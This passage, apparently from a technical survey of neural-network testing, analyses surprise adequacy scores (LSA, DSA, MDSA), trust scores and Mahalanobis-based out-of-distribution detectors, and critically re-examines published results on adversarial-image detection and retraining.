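| 2.4 | 0.47 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| −40 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |

The trust score and the 2026 formula both rank the input at 2.4 as more suspicious than the one at −2, which fits the boundary interpretation better. But neither measures only closeness to a boundary. For an input as far out as −40, the distances to the two classes are nearly the same relative to their size, so the trust score approaches 1, as it does in the gap between the classes. Because the 2026 formula can reverse the order of inputs, "DSA" results from different papers are comparable only if the papers measured the second distance from the same point.

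The scores are nevertheless related. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the reference point to the nearest other class can't exceed the length of a detour through the new input. If both scores use the same groups of traces and no filter, it follows that

$$DSA(x) \geq \frac{1}{1 + \xi(x)}$$

An input with a trust score of 1, equally far from its predicted class and another, must therefore have a DSA of at least 0.5. An input whose trace coincides with one from another class has a trust score of 0 and a DSA of at least 1. A low trust score thus guarantees a fairly high DSA, so the boundary interpretation holds in that direction. However, a high DSA does not guarantee a low trust score, as the input at −2 shows.

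Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Even the best possible classifier errs on ambiguous inputs, so agreeing with it does not guarantee a correct prediction. In their experiments, the trust score identified errors better than the classifier's own confidence on small datasets with few dimensions. It gave little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Most of the evidence for DSA also comes from image classifiers, so DSA needs the same comparison with the network's own confidence.

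### Distance to the k-th nearest trace

An even simpler score ignores classes altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take the trace from the layer before the output, scale it to length 1, and measure its distance to the $k$-th nearest of the training traces, which they have scaled in the same way:

$$z = \frac{\alpha_N(x)}{\|\alpha_N(x)\|}, \qquad r_k(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

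Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest scaled training trace. The detector flags an input as out-of-distribution when $r_k$ exceeds a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes one way to set the threshold, which is to calculate the same distance for every reference input and choose the value that only a small share of those distances exceed. With 50,000 reference inputs and a 5% share, the threshold is the 47,500th smallest distance. This method requires no examples of out-of-distribution inputs.

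Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest reduces the influence of an isolated trace. In the one-neuron example, without the scaling, adding the isolated trace at −4 cut the DSA of the input at −3 by five sixths, but the distance from that input to its second nearest trace falls only from 4 to 3. Sun and colleagues chose much larger values of $k$ by validation: 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

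Because the method ignores classes, it cannot detect some conflicts between an input's predicted class and the classes of nearby traces. If the network predicts A for an input whose trace lies in the middle of class B, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is small, but DSA is high. Such conflicts are more likely in earlier layers, because inputs with similar traces in the last hidden layer usually get the same prediction.

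The scaling was essential. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary inputs tended to have longer traces than out-of-distribution ones, so the traces of ordinary inputs could lie far apart. On ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the detector wrongly accepted about 38% of out-of-distribution images with scaling and nearly all of them without it.

This could be a problem for DSA, which Kim and colleagues define on unscaled traces. An out-of-distribution image that activates most neurons weakly might be closer to its reference point than many ordinary images are to theirs, and so get a low score. Dividing by $dist_b$ doesn't correct for this, since $dist_b$ involves only training traces. Sun and colleagues didn't test DSA, and their ImageNet network was trained with a special objective that draws images of the same class together, so the size of the effect on DSA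 is unknown.

Their timings suggest that nearest-neighbour scores can be practical even with a large training set. Searching all of ImageNet's training traces with a specialised library brought the time per image to about 10.5 milliseconds, compared with 7 for reading off the network's confidence. With a random 1% of the traces and $k$ reduced to 10, the extra time was too small to appear in the timings, and the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector wrongly accepted rose by less than one percentage point. DSA's search for a reference point could use the same library.

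## Mahalanobis distance on activations

LSA and DSA compare a new input with stored training traces one at a time. Mahalanobis distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) replaces the stored traces of a class with their mean and covariance matrix. Once the tester has calculated these, they can score new inputs without the training data. Kim, Feldt and colleagues introduced MDSA in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) because LSA was too slow for a road-scene network with a very large number of training traces.

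### Definition

Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of the training traces of the predicted class $c$, and $S_c$ their covariance matrix. Then

$$MDSA(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha_N(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, S_c^{-1}\, (\alpha_N(x)-\mu_c)}$$

For a single neuron, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the new activation and the mean. For several neurons, the inverse covariance matrix scales the deviation in each direction relative to the spread of the training traces in that direction.

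If two uncorrelated neurons have a mean of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, the traces (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{2^2/4} = 1$ and $\sqrt{2^2/0.25} = 4$, because a deviation of 2 is ordinary for the first neuron and very unusual for the second.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The trace (1, 1) scores 1.0, but (1, −1) scores 4.5, although each activation is one standard deviation from its mean. A score computed from each neuron separately would not detect that the second combination is unusual.

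In their 2023 article, Kim and colleagues print the formula with the covariance matrix in place of its inverse. This must be a misprint, since their estimate of the running time includes a matrix inversion and the 2020 paper has the inverse. Anyone who programs the score from the printed formula will get wrong results. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, it gives 4 for (2, 0) and 1 for (0, 2), but the correct values are 1 and 4.

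### A single Gaussian in place of many kernels

MDSA is closely related to LSA. If the traces of a class follow a Gaussian distribution over $d$ neurons, the negative logarithm of their density is

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,MDSA(x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det S_c + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every input in the class. In the first example they add up to 1.84, so the two traces have negative log-densities of 2.34 and 9.84. Within a class, MDSA therefore ranks inputs exactly as LSA would if it fitted one Gaussian to the whole class instead of placing a kernel on every training trace.

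MDSA and LSA compare inputs from different classes differently, because MDSA omits the determinant term. That term raises the LSA of ordinary inputs in a widely spread class. Under MDSA, ordinary members of wide and narrow classes score about the same, and multiplying all activations by ten does not change the scores.

MDSA is zero at the class mean, but its typical values depend on the size of the layer. If the traces are Gaussian, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages $d$, the number of neurons in the layer. With 128 neurons, nearly all ordinary inputs would have an MDSA between 9 and 14.

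Real activation traces can have very large Mahalanobis distances. For a 128-neuron layer of their MNIST network, Kim and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 2,000 into 1,000 equal intervals. The scores of the ordinary test images fell in 53.5% of these intervals, so at least one image must have scored above 1,000. This may happen when a neuron hardly varies within a class. If the neuron's standard deviation is 0.001 and its activation for an image is 1 unit from its mean, that neuron alone produces a score of 1,000.

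### The detector of Lee and colleagues

The Mahalanobis distance was already in use for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues had proposed it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their detector differs from MDSA in several ways:

| | MDSA | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Class of comparison | The predicted class | The class with the nearest mean |
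| Covariance matrix | One for each class | One shared by all classes |
| Layers | One | Several, with learned weights |
| Change to the input before scoring | None | A small perturbation that reduces the distance |

The shared covariance matrix comes from a theoretical argument. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the quadratic term of the log-density is the same for all classes and cancels when they are compared. The remaining terms are linear in the trace, as in a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues concluded that the traces of a softmax classifier "might" also be Gaussian. The converse doesn't follow, because a softmax layer also works with traces that have many other distributions. But they also found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network's own prediction.

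A shared covariance matrix averages the spread of the classes, so it misjudges distances when their spreads differ. Suppose two equally large classes have variances of 1 and 9 for one neuron, so the shared variance is 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the narrow class is four standard deviations out, but its distance under the shared matrix is 1.8. An input 6 units from the mean of the wide class is only two standard deviations out, but its distance is 2.7. MDSA uses a separate matrix for each class and correctly ranks the first input as more surprising, provided each class has enough traces to estimate its matrix reliably.

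The choice between the predicted and the nearest class matters when they differ. If the network predicts 9 for an image whose trace lies at the mean of the 4s, MDSA is large, but the distance to the nearest class is 0. As with DSA, the two classes are unlikely to differ in the last hidden layer.

Much of the detector's success came from the parts that MDSA lacks. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, gave it house numbers from SVHN as out-of-distribution inputs, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. These are the shares of house numbers that each version caught:

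| Version | House numbers caught | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Distance in one layer | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Distance with perturbed inputs | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Distance in several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Distance with both additions | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The one-layer distance, the version closest to MDSA, beat the class probability by a clear margin but missed almost half of the house numbers.

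The additions also require tuning. Lee and colleagues learned the layer weights from 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images of house numbers, so the detector was tuned on examples of what it had to find. When they tuned it on adversarial examples instead, the share of house numbers it caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and for a network trained on CIFAR-100 it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) says more generally that learned layer weights can help on a particular benchmark but may be tied to the data used to set them.

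Results for the full detector don't show how well MDSA performs. Lee and colleagues' full detector reached a ROC-AUC of 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 network. Kim and colleagues used MDSA in one layer of a different CIFAR-10 network against the same attack and got 48.9%, no better than chance.

### Subtracting what all classes share

Lee and colleagues' distance works best on inputs that look nothing like the training data, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Ren, Fort and colleagues showed in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) that it often fails on inputs that resemble the training data but belong to new classes, such as a CIFAR-10 photograph given to a network trained on CIFAR-100.

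To find out why, they split the distance into contributions from independent directions in the layer. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly further out than ordinary ones in the 120 directions where the training traces varied most, but the two groups were equally far out in the remaining directions. Because the distance adds up all directions, the uninformative ones hid much of the difference.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance. If $MD_k$ is the squared distance to the mean of class $k$ with the shared covariance, and $MD_0$ the squared distance to the mean of all training traces with the covariance of the whole training set, then

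$$RMD(x) = \min_k \big(MD_k(x) - MD_0(x)\big)$$

Up to a constant, this is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely the trace is under a single Gaussian for all training data than under the best class Gaussian.

Suppose two equally large classes have means of −5 and 5 in one neuron, with a variance of 1 in each class. Its variance over all traces is then 26. A second neuron has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes, so it carries no information about the class.

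| | Input at (5, 3) | Input at (2, 0) | Input at (5, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the nearest class | 9 | 9 | 10,000 |
| Squared distance to all traces | 9.96 | 0.15 | 10,000.96 |
| Relative distance | −0.96 | 8.85 | −0.96 |

The plain distance doesn't distinguish the first two inputs. The relative distance is high for the second, which lies in the gap between the classes, but not for the first, because it excludes deviation in the uninformative neuron. It excludes that deviation whatever its size, so the third input also appears ordinary. If darkness affects the traces of all classes alike, a tester who uses the relative distance to find photographs far darker than any in the training set could miss them.

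On inputs from new classes, the relative distance improved ROC-AUC in all three tests with networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch:

| Training data and unfamiliar inputs | Mahalanobis | Relative | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomic sequences, with sequences from new classes | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

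The plain distance did worse than the class probability every time, and the relative distance did better by only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The plain distance can do better on other kinds of unfamiliar input. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that it was better than scores based on the network's predictions at detecting resampling, shuffled channels and a changed reference electrode in recordings of brain activity.

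The plain distance was also unstable during training. On the genomic data, its ROC-AUC reached 66.2% early on and then fell to 53.1%, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy.

The relative distance isn't always needed. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained vision network on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 images and the relative distance 93.1%. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. In a genomic network, however, the relative distance still scored higher after fine-tuning, at 72.0% compared with 55.9% for the plain distance.

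### Scaling traces to length 1

The length of a trace can also dominate the score. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein examined an accurate vision network for which the distance worked badly. Under the Gaussian assumption, the traces of a class should all have roughly the same length, but in this network lengths varied greatly both within and between classes. Short traces got low distances and long ones got high distances, whether or not the image came from the training distribution.

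A plain black image causes little activity in a network, so its trace is short and its distance is low. This helps explain why this network failed 10 of 17 tests with such simple synthetic images when the distance was unscaled.

Müller and Hein divide every trace by its length before calculating the means, shared covariance and distances. The traces (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the proportions between activations affect the distances. Sun and colleagues had used the same scaling because ordinary inputs had longer traces in their networks, but Müller and Hein found this pattern does not hold in general.

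They tested the change on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of out-of-distribution images, again with thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images. The average share of out-of-distribution images that the detector wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. With the relative distance it fell from 41.8% to 38.9%, and with the highest class probability it was 52.7%. The network with the synthetic images now passed all 17 tests.

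Three of the 44 networks did slightly worse with scaling. Two of them came from a training recipe that already produces traces of fairly regular length, so scaling had little to correct. The largest improvement, from 95.5% to 44.5%, was for a network trained to place images of the same class close together.

It is unclear how much MDSA would gain from scaling. Part of the improvement comes from making the spread of different classes more similar, which a shared covariance matrix requires but MDSA's separate matrices do not. However, irregular activation vector lengths within a class also affect a separate matrix. Scaling also discards information, so the scaled distance can't detect a fault that shows only in how strongly the neurons respond.

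*MahaVar* (2026) bases its detector on the variance of an input's distances to all the class means, since an ordinary input tends to be close to one mean and much further from the others. *CORE* (2026) reports that scores based on hidden-layer activations differ more between convolutional networks and transformers than other kinds of score do. This is a reason for caution about the evidence on MDSA, which comes largely from convolutional networks.

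### Classes with too few traces

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. For 64 neurons, each matrix has 2,080 distinct entries. As with LSA, a matrix estimated from too few traces has no inverse, so 64 neurons require at least 65 traces per class.

A class with two neurons and two traces, at (0, 0) and (2, 2), shows the problem. Its mean is (1, 1), and its traces vary only along the diagonal. For a new trace off the diagonal, the formula divides by a variance of zero. Some software avoids this error by using a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variance. The trace (51, −49) would then score 0, the same as a trace at the mean.

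Kim and colleagues also calculated MDSA from the 10% sample of CIFAR-100 on which LSA had failed, with only about 50 traces per class. MDSA could still be computed, but the rank correlation between its scores and those from the full training set was only 0.64, compared with 0.96 for 30% of the data. In the same article, they justify their running-time estimate by assuming that a trace typically has far more entries than there are training inputs, but the covariance matrix would then have no inverse.

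Scores can be misleading even when the covariance matrix is invertible. For Gaussian traces over 64 neurons, the squared distances of the training traces average about 64. For new inputs from the same distribution, the average is 65 if the class has 5,000 training traces, 74 if it has 500, and 188 if it has only 100. The covariance matrix is fitted to the training traces, so new traces are further away on average. In a ranking of all test inputs by distance, ordinary members of a small class would appear near the top because their class is small.

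Sharing one matrix across all classes largely avoids this, although the class means still have to be estimated separately. Lee and colleagues found that their detector kept working well when they trained on less CIFAR-10 data.

Another remedy is to add a small constant to each variance, as Weiss and Tonella did for LSA. In MDSA, as in LSA, this makes the inverse stable but makes the score less sensitive to differences in the directions where the traces vary least. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that the distance therefore misses small differences in those directions, and so fails for networks whose traces vary almost entirely in a few others.

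### Classes with several clusters

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, lists two main limitations of the Mahalanobis distance. It is sensitive to the covariance estimate, and it assumes that the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud. A class can easily violate that assumption, since sevens with and without a crossbar, for example, might form two separate clusters.

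Suppose half of a class's 5,000 training traces for one neuron cluster around −5 and half around 5, each cluster with a variance of 1. The class has a mean of 0, where there are no training traces, and a variance of 26. An input at 0 gets an MDSA of 0, the lowest possible score, while a typical member of the class at 5 gets 0.98.

Weiss and Tonella describe two variants for such cases, which come from an earlier study of language networks. Multimodal LSA replaces the kernel density estimate with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of a few Gaussians that each have their own mean and covariance:

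$$MLSA(x) = -\log \sum_{j} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}\big(\alpha_N(x);\, \mu_j, S_j\big)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of traces in component $j$. Multimodal MDSA divides the traces into clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each trace to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves each centre to the mean of its traces, until the assignments stop changing. It then fits a separate MDSA to each cluster and scores a new input with the MDSA of the cluster whose centre is nearest.

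| Score | Input at 0 | Input at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MDSA | 0 | 0.98 |
| LSA | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian mixture (MLSA) | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| K-means with one distance per cluster (MMDSA) | 5 | 0 |

Both variants flag the input at 0 as unusual. LSA does too in this example, but it would lose most of this advantage in a large layer, where its kernels are nearly as wide as the whole class.

K-means is the cruder of the two methods because it places the border between two clusters halfway between their centres, even if one cluster is much wider than the other. Outlying members of the wide cluster can then be assigned to the narrow one and inflate its covariance.

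Weiss and Tonella point out that MDSA is already a multimodal score when it is computed separately for each class, with each predicted class serving as a cluster. Testers can combine the methods by looking for clusters within each class, but each split leaves fewer traces for estimating each covariance matrix. On CIFAR-100, five clusters per class would leave about 100 traces per cluster. With so few traces, the distances of ordinary new inputs would be far too large in a layer of 64 neurons.

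The gain from mixtures may also be small. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fitted Gaussians to the activations of a language model and used the densities to find the ungrammatical sentence in a pair. Mixtures of up to 16 Gaussians were only slightly more accurate than a single one, not enough to justify the longer training time. Using a full covariance matrix, which includes the correlations between neurons, helped more, raising accuracy from 75.5% to 83.0%. Müller and Hein report that mixtures have worked for image networks on small datasets with changes to the training procedure, but that nobody has yet adapted them successfully to networks already trained on ImageNet.

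### Running time and agreement

In their 2023 article, Kim and colleagues measured the rank correlations between the three scores and the running time of each. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Dave-2, like Chauffeur, is a steering network, so DSA doesn't apply to it.

| Network | LSA | DSA | MDSA | LSA and MDSA | LSA and DSA | DSA and MDSA |
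|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84 s | 494 s | 8 s | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 325 s | 1,805 s | 16 s | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 s | 432 s | 26 s | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27 s | 333 s | 20 s | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Dave-2 | 68 s | – | 0.08 s | 0.73 | – | – |
| Chauffeur | 92 s | – | 0.14 s | 0.88 | – | – |

MDSA was the fastest throughout, because the computation for each new input doesn't grow with the training set. Its advantage over LSA shrinks when there are many classes, since LSA then compares an input with only a small group of traces. On CIFAR-100, LSA took 27 seconds and MDSA took 20. On ImageNet, where running the training images through the network took most of the time, MDSA needed only 6% less time than LSA.

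The times also reflect the software: Weiss and colleagues' faster program needed only seconds for DSA on MNIST.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores are largely correlated, with an average correlation of 0.72, and recommend MDSA for general use because it requires the least computation. This is reasonable for LSA and MDSA, which both measure a trace against the covariance of its class, though a correlation of 0.67 on MNIST still allows considerable disagreement. DSA uses plain distances and also depends on where the other classes lie.

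On CIFAR-10, an image's LSA barely predicts its DSA rank, and the attacks a tester can detect depend on which score they use. For one attack that keeps altering an image after the network has started to misclassify it, LSA and MDSA had ROC-AUCs of over 99%, while DSA had 66%. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, DSA had 80%, while LSA and MDSA had about 50%. A tester who replaced DSA with MDSA to save time would therefore detect the first attack much better but Carlini and Wagner's no better than chance.

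Two scores can correlate highly over a whole test set and still disagree on the hundred most surprising inputs, which a tester would label first. *MetaSel* evaluates LSA, DSA and MDSA as separate metrics, and these correlations support that choice.

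## Whether surprise scores predict errors and guide retraining

LSA, DSA and MDSA measure how unusual an input's trace is, but a tester wants to know whether a network makes more errors on inputs with unusual traces. In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested whether networks are less accurate on more surprising images, whether surprise separates adversarial images from ordinary ones, and whether it helps in choosing images for further training. They repeated these experiments on more networks in 2023, and most of the retraining benefit disappeared.

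### Networks and attacks

The experiments used these networks:

| Data | Network | Result on ordinary test data, 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional, 5 layers | 99.31% | 99.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 12 layers | 82.27% | 81.88% |
| SVHN | Convolutional, 6 layers | – | 92.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 44 layers | – | 50.54% |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3, 93 layers | – | 76.28% |
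| Road images | Dave-2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Road images | Chauffeur | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The percentages are accuracies. For the two steering networks, the figure is the mean squared error of the predicted angle, so lower is better.

Kim and colleagues altered the classifiers' test images with five attacks that Feinman and colleagues describe. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this in many smaller steps. One version, BIM-A, stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while BIM-B continues. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) repeatedly alters the two pixels that most shift the output towards a chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) uses optimization to find a small but effective change. The attack experiments did not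 include ImageNet, and there are no JSMA results for CIFAR-100.

The modified road images for Dave-2 came from DeepXplore, which changed the lighting or covered parts of the scene with black rectangles. The images for Chauffeur came from DeepTest, a program that shifts, rotates, blurs and otherwise transforms road images.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

To test whether surprise correlates with errors, Kim and colleagues sorted the unaltered test images by surprise and measured accuracy on increasingly large sets. One curve starts with the least surprising images and adds more surprising ones, while another starts with the most surprising. A reference curve shows the average of 20 random orders and stays roughly level.

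On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as the sets included more surprising images. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found the same on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

This is the best evidence in either paper that networks err more often on unfamiliar inputs. Nobody had selected or altered these images to make the networks fail, and the pattern holds across networks whose error counts range from 64 of 10,000 images to nearly 12,000 of 50,000.

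The curves don't show how strong the association is, though. Kim and colleagues give no ROC-AUC or APFD for finding misclassified images. The curves are also cumulative, which smooths out changes in accuracy. If the network gets 99% of the 5,000 least surprising images right but only 93% of the next 1,000, the curve falls only from 99% to 98%.

Differences between classes could produce part of the pattern. Suppose a network is right about 95% of the images it labels "truck" and 65% of those it labels "cat", and the traces of the "cat" images are more spread out. The "cat" images will then tend to have higher LSA and DSA, and accuracy will fall along the curve even if the images wrongly labeled "cat" are no more surprising than the correctly labeled ones. Sorting images separately within each predicted class would rule this out. *SADL Experiment Result*, the COINSE research group's companion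 page to the 2018 paper, breaks down the DSA of adversarial images by class, but has accuracy curves only for whole test sets. The MDSA curves make it less likely that class differences explain the whole pattern, because MDSA adjusts for the spread of each class.

The evaluation also lacks a comparison with the network's own output. Ordering inputs by their highest class probability would produce falling curves too, and it takes almost no extra computation.

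The evidence for the steering networks is only visual. Kim and colleagues picked altered road images with low, medium and high surprise, and judged that the more surprising ones were harder to recognise. Some of the high-scoring images for Dave-2 had no obvious distortion, only a brownish tint, and the researchers attributed their scores to the rarity of that tint in the training data. The tint could well be harmless to the steering, and plotting steering error against surprise would have shown whether it was.

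### Separating adversarial from ordinary images

For the detection experiment, Kim and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with each of the five methods. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a score into a probability, on the surprise of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attacked images. They then tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. With DSA calculated over all neurons, the ROC-AUC was:

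| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.34% | 76.81% |
| BIM-A | 99.38% | 72.93% |
| BIM-B | 96.97% | 71.66% |
| JSMA | 97.10% | 88.96% |
| C&W | 99.04% | 92.84% |

The higher figures in the paper's introduction, 100% for MNIST and 94.53% for CIFAR-10, come from the most favourable combinations of layer and attack. Weiss and colleagues later reproduced parts of the original MNIST results.

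With a single surprise score as input, logistic regression can only keep the order of the images or reverse it. A result below 50% can therefore mean either that attacked images are less surprising than ordinary ones or that the regression learned the wrong direction from its training sample. In 2023, Kim and colleagues fitted the regression on just 1% of the images. For LSA and the C&W attack on MNIST, they got 64.45%, 33.64% and 68.88% with variance filters that kept 111, 120 and 128 neurons. Reversing the order for the middle filter would give 66.36%, which is between the other two results, so the regression may have learned the wrong direction there.

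The results support the assumption that traces reflect differences in how a network handles its inputs. But they are weak evidence that surprise is useful for testing, because someone who has generated an adversarial image already knows, without a surprise score, that the network gets it wrong.

DSA also seems to partly detect the attack instead of the error. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 18% of ordinary test images, which count as negative cases in this experiment. A score that perfectly separated right predictions from wrong ones, and measured nothing else, couldn't distinguish those images from the attacked ones, so its ROC-AUC would be about 91%. DSA reached 92.84% on the C&W images, so it must have responded to some other difference between attacked and ordinary images. ROC-AUC in this experiment is therefore a poor measure of how well a score would find the misclassified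 ordinary images.

Kim and colleagues also left out the noisy images that Feinman and colleagues had used as a control, so their results don't show whether DSA responds to the attack or to any change in the pixels.

None of the attacks was designed to keep surprise low either. Tramèr (2021) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that researchers who re-evaluated published detectors of adversarial examples completely broke many of them.

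### Retraining and the 77.5% gain

Kim and colleagues designed the retraining experiment to show the value of a varied set of inputs. They defined four ranges of surprise, each starting at the bottom of the scale and covering a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. From each range they drew 100 attacked images at random and trained the network on them for five more epochs, or passes through the images. They then measured its accuracy on all the images from that attack. The published figures are averages of 20 runs.

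According to the abstract, sampling by surprise improved accuracy against adversarial examples "by up to 77.5%". This figure comes from MNIST with FGSM and DSA. Accuracy was 15.60% after training on images from the lowest quarter of the surprise range and 27.69% after training on images from the full range. That is a relative gain of 77.5%, but only 12 percentage points, and the retrained network still got more than 72% of the attacked images wrong. The paper's text gives the higher accuracy as 28.69%, which must be a misprint because it would make the gain 84%.

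These are the accuracies for MNIST with FGSM in both papers:

| Score | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, 2018 | 11.65% | 15.60% | 19.67% | 26.37% | 27.69% |
| LSA, 2018 | 11.65% | 25.81% | 28.45% | 29.66% | 23.70% |
| DSA, 2023 | 12.29% | 24.57% | 28.03% | 27.67% | 28.86% |
| LSA, 2023 | 12.29% | 23.37% | 26.83% | 28.45% | 26.87% |
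| MDSA, 2023 | 12.29% | 24.16% | 26.24% | 27.51% | 28.61% |

Even in 2018, the result depended on which surprise score was used. With LSA, the full range did worse than the lowest quarter against the same attack. The full range was best in 13 of the 23 combinations of network, score and attack. About six would be expected if the range made no difference, so the results somewhat favoured the full range, although it was never best for Dave-2.

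The 77.5% figure nevertheless appears in the programme of ICSE, the software engineering conference that published the paper and gave it a "Results Reproduced" badge. The instructions that Kim, Feldt and Yoo published with their code cover surprise, coverage and ROC-AUC but don't mention retraining, so the badge may not apply to the retraining result. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review of research conducted with the company Axis Communications, used the finding to advise practitioners to improve accuracy by retraining on inputs sampled by surprise adequacy. A team at Axis had compared surprise adequacy with other metrics and chosen a different one.

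### The 2023 repeat

When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newly trained MNIST network, the headline accuracy gain fell from 77.5% to 17%. Retraining on inputs from the full range of surprise scores gave about the same accuracy as before, but retraining on inputs from the lowest quarter gave accuracy nine points higher. The original gain was so large mainly because accuracy for the lowest quarter had been unusually low.

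Another MNIST result did not replicate. In 2018, retraining on C&W images chosen by LSA raised accuracy on such images from 9% to about 92%, whichever range of LSA scores the images came from. In 2023, accuracy never exceeded 16.41% with any score or range.

The other results from 2023 vary a great deal. The table shows accuracy after retraining on the lowest quarter and on the full range:

| Network and attack | Before | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
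|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM-B | 0.9% | 21.4% → 14.9% | 10.9% → 14.4% | 21.8% → 14.7% |
| SVHN, BIM-A | 0.0% | 47.0% → 46.6% | 47.0% → 48.5% | 47.8% → 48.4% |
| SVHN, C&W | 0.0% | 85.9% → 86.0% | 85.9% → 86.1% | 85.9% → 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 2.3% | 36.2% → 45.7% | 36.2% → 46.0% | 34.7% → 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100, BIM-A | 44.4% | 41.0% → 40.6% | 41.3% → 39.7% | 41.3% → 39.9% |

On MNIST with BIM-B, accuracy fell steadily as the range widened for LSA and MDSA, while for DSA it peaked at 23.1% with the lower half. On SVHN, retraining on 100 attacked images raised accuracy on C&W images from zero to about 86%, but the choice of images made little difference. A wider range helped most clearly on CIFAR-10 with C&W, where accuracy rose by around ten points for all three scores, mostly when the range grew from the lowest quarter to the lower half.

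On CIFAR-100, retraining never improved accuracy against FGSM, BIM-A or BIM-B, whichever range the images came from. On Dave-2, the full range gave the lowest steering error in all six cases, although it had never been best in 2018. Most of that improvement came from retraining itself rather than the choice of range. With LSA and changed lighting, for instance, the error fell from 0.249 to 0.076 with the lowest quarter and to 0.060 with the full range.

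Kim and colleagues report that the full range won in 39 of 66 combinations. Their tables contain only 63 combinations, because CIFAR-100 has no JSMA results, and the full range won in 36 of them, or 57%, the same share as in 2018. A wider range seems to help slightly more often than not, but many of the wins are tiny. On SVHN with BIM-A and DSA, for example, the full range won by 48.47% to 48.46%.

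### The missing random control

The experiment can't show whether choosing training images by surprise works better than choosing them at random, because sampling from the full range is close to random choice. If every image in a range is equally likely to be drawn, a sample from the full range is a random sample of all the attacked images except any that score above the upper bound.

The 2023 results fit this reading. If using the full range amounts to random selection, the choice of score shouldn't matter, and on MNIST the full-range accuracies for LSA, DSA and MDSA are within two percentage points of each other for every attack. In 2018, LSA and DSA also agreed to within four points for four attacks, but for C&W their accuracies were 92.56% and 13.61%. Perhaps one of the upper bounds excluded most of the C&W images, or the runs differed in something other than the choice of images. Either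 way, it is hard to attribute the 92.56% to surprise.

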